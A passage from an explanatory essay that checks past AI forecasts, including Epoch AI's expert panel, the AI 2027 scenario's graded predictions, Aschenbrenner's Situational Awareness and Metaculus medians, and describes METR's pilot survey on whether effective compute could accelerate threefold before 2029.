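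These respondents had assumed that revenue would multiply, and many of them believed that AI would soon speed up its own development, but they still expected too little. Epoch AI reports that in many of their written reasons, they extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. This made the forecast too low because the growth rate rose.

The panel's latest forecast of a physical input cannot be checked yet. In late 2025 the median expert expected the world's largest data centres, those of at least 100 MW, to have a total capacity of 92 GW by the end of 2030. That is growth of about 17 per cent a year from the IEA's estimate of 36 GW for 2024. The forecast is in the middle of the IEA's own projections of 62 to 108 GW, and superforecasters expected slightly less, at 86 GW. Power capacity can grow more slowly than spending, but the large cloud companies' capital spending has been growing much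 faster, at 70 per cent a year.

### Forecasts that counted on feedback

AI progress has so far been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's numerical predictions and concluded that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change that takes 13 months in the scenario takes 20 in reality. The project first averaged the results within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then averaged the categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent, but seven of them were about compute, so that category would have made up almost half of the average.

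The scenario was most accurate about money and computing power. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, and compute grew at about the expected rate, although the forecasters thought no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI's market value reached 500 billion dollars about four months later than in the scenario. One of the forecasters later commented on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions.

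The scenario was less accurate about how much AI speeds up AI research, the loop that drives the rest of its story. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project explains that its starting figure was too high. The scenario came out before METR's trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools, and the project now thinks that the speed-up in late 2025 was only about as large as it had assumed for early 2025. Huber and Mills's forecast of computers' electricity use also started from a figure that was too high. The error means that the research loop started further from the speed-ups the scenario forecast, but it does not show that the loop is growing more slowly than the scenario assumed.

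The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as a working figure. Part of the change may come from the choice of predictions. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, which probably raised the grade. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which may have lowered it. The higher grade is therefore not proof that progress sped up. The forecasters also graded their own predictions and estimated some of the outcomes themselves.

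Not every date in the scenario was its writers' best guess. The scenario had a superhuman coder, an AI system better than the best human programmers, arriving in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's model put it in December 2028, and Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030. A scenario can still be a better guide than a forecast of almost no change if events move at three-quarters of its pace.

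Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also relied on feedback in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to a scorecard of the essay two years later, AI revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard also marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open. Revenue forecasts have therefore been both too low and too high, and Aschenbrenner's was too high even though revenue was growing extremely fast.

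On the public forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026. To qualify, a single system must pass a fixed set of tests, one of which is the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The later date may not mean that progress disappointed forecasters, because a median moves whenever time passes without the event. If a forecaster always gives the event a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next year, her median date is always about three years away, so it moves a year later every year even though her opinion hasn't changed. Companies may also have little interest in building one system to pass these particular tests.

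### A forecast of acceleration

None of these outcomes shows whether AI can make AI progress accelerate. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey that directly addressed this. The survey question concerns effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

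A threefold acceleration in exponential growth means cubing the yearly growth factor. Suppose that effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, fivefold from physical compute and twofold from better algorithms. After the acceleration, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. If physical compute kept growing fivefold, algorithms would have to supply a 200-fold gain every year. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

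METR also asked how the odds would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5 per cent. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two different answers could shift these medians noticeably. METR notes that the experts were not a representative sample of the field.

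The last two-year period that counts runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. To settle the question, a panel of experts would compare an earlier and a later model, using benchmarks and other evidence of their economic value. The panel would then estimate how much more compute the earlier algorithms would have needed to match the later model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. A factor of a million would be too large to test directly, so the panel would have to extrapolate from much smaller training runs.

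A positive result would not identify the cause either, because a surge of investment could also raise effective compute. The case for feedback from AI research would be much stronger if algorithms improved far faster while the number of staff and chips at laboratories kept growing at the old rates.
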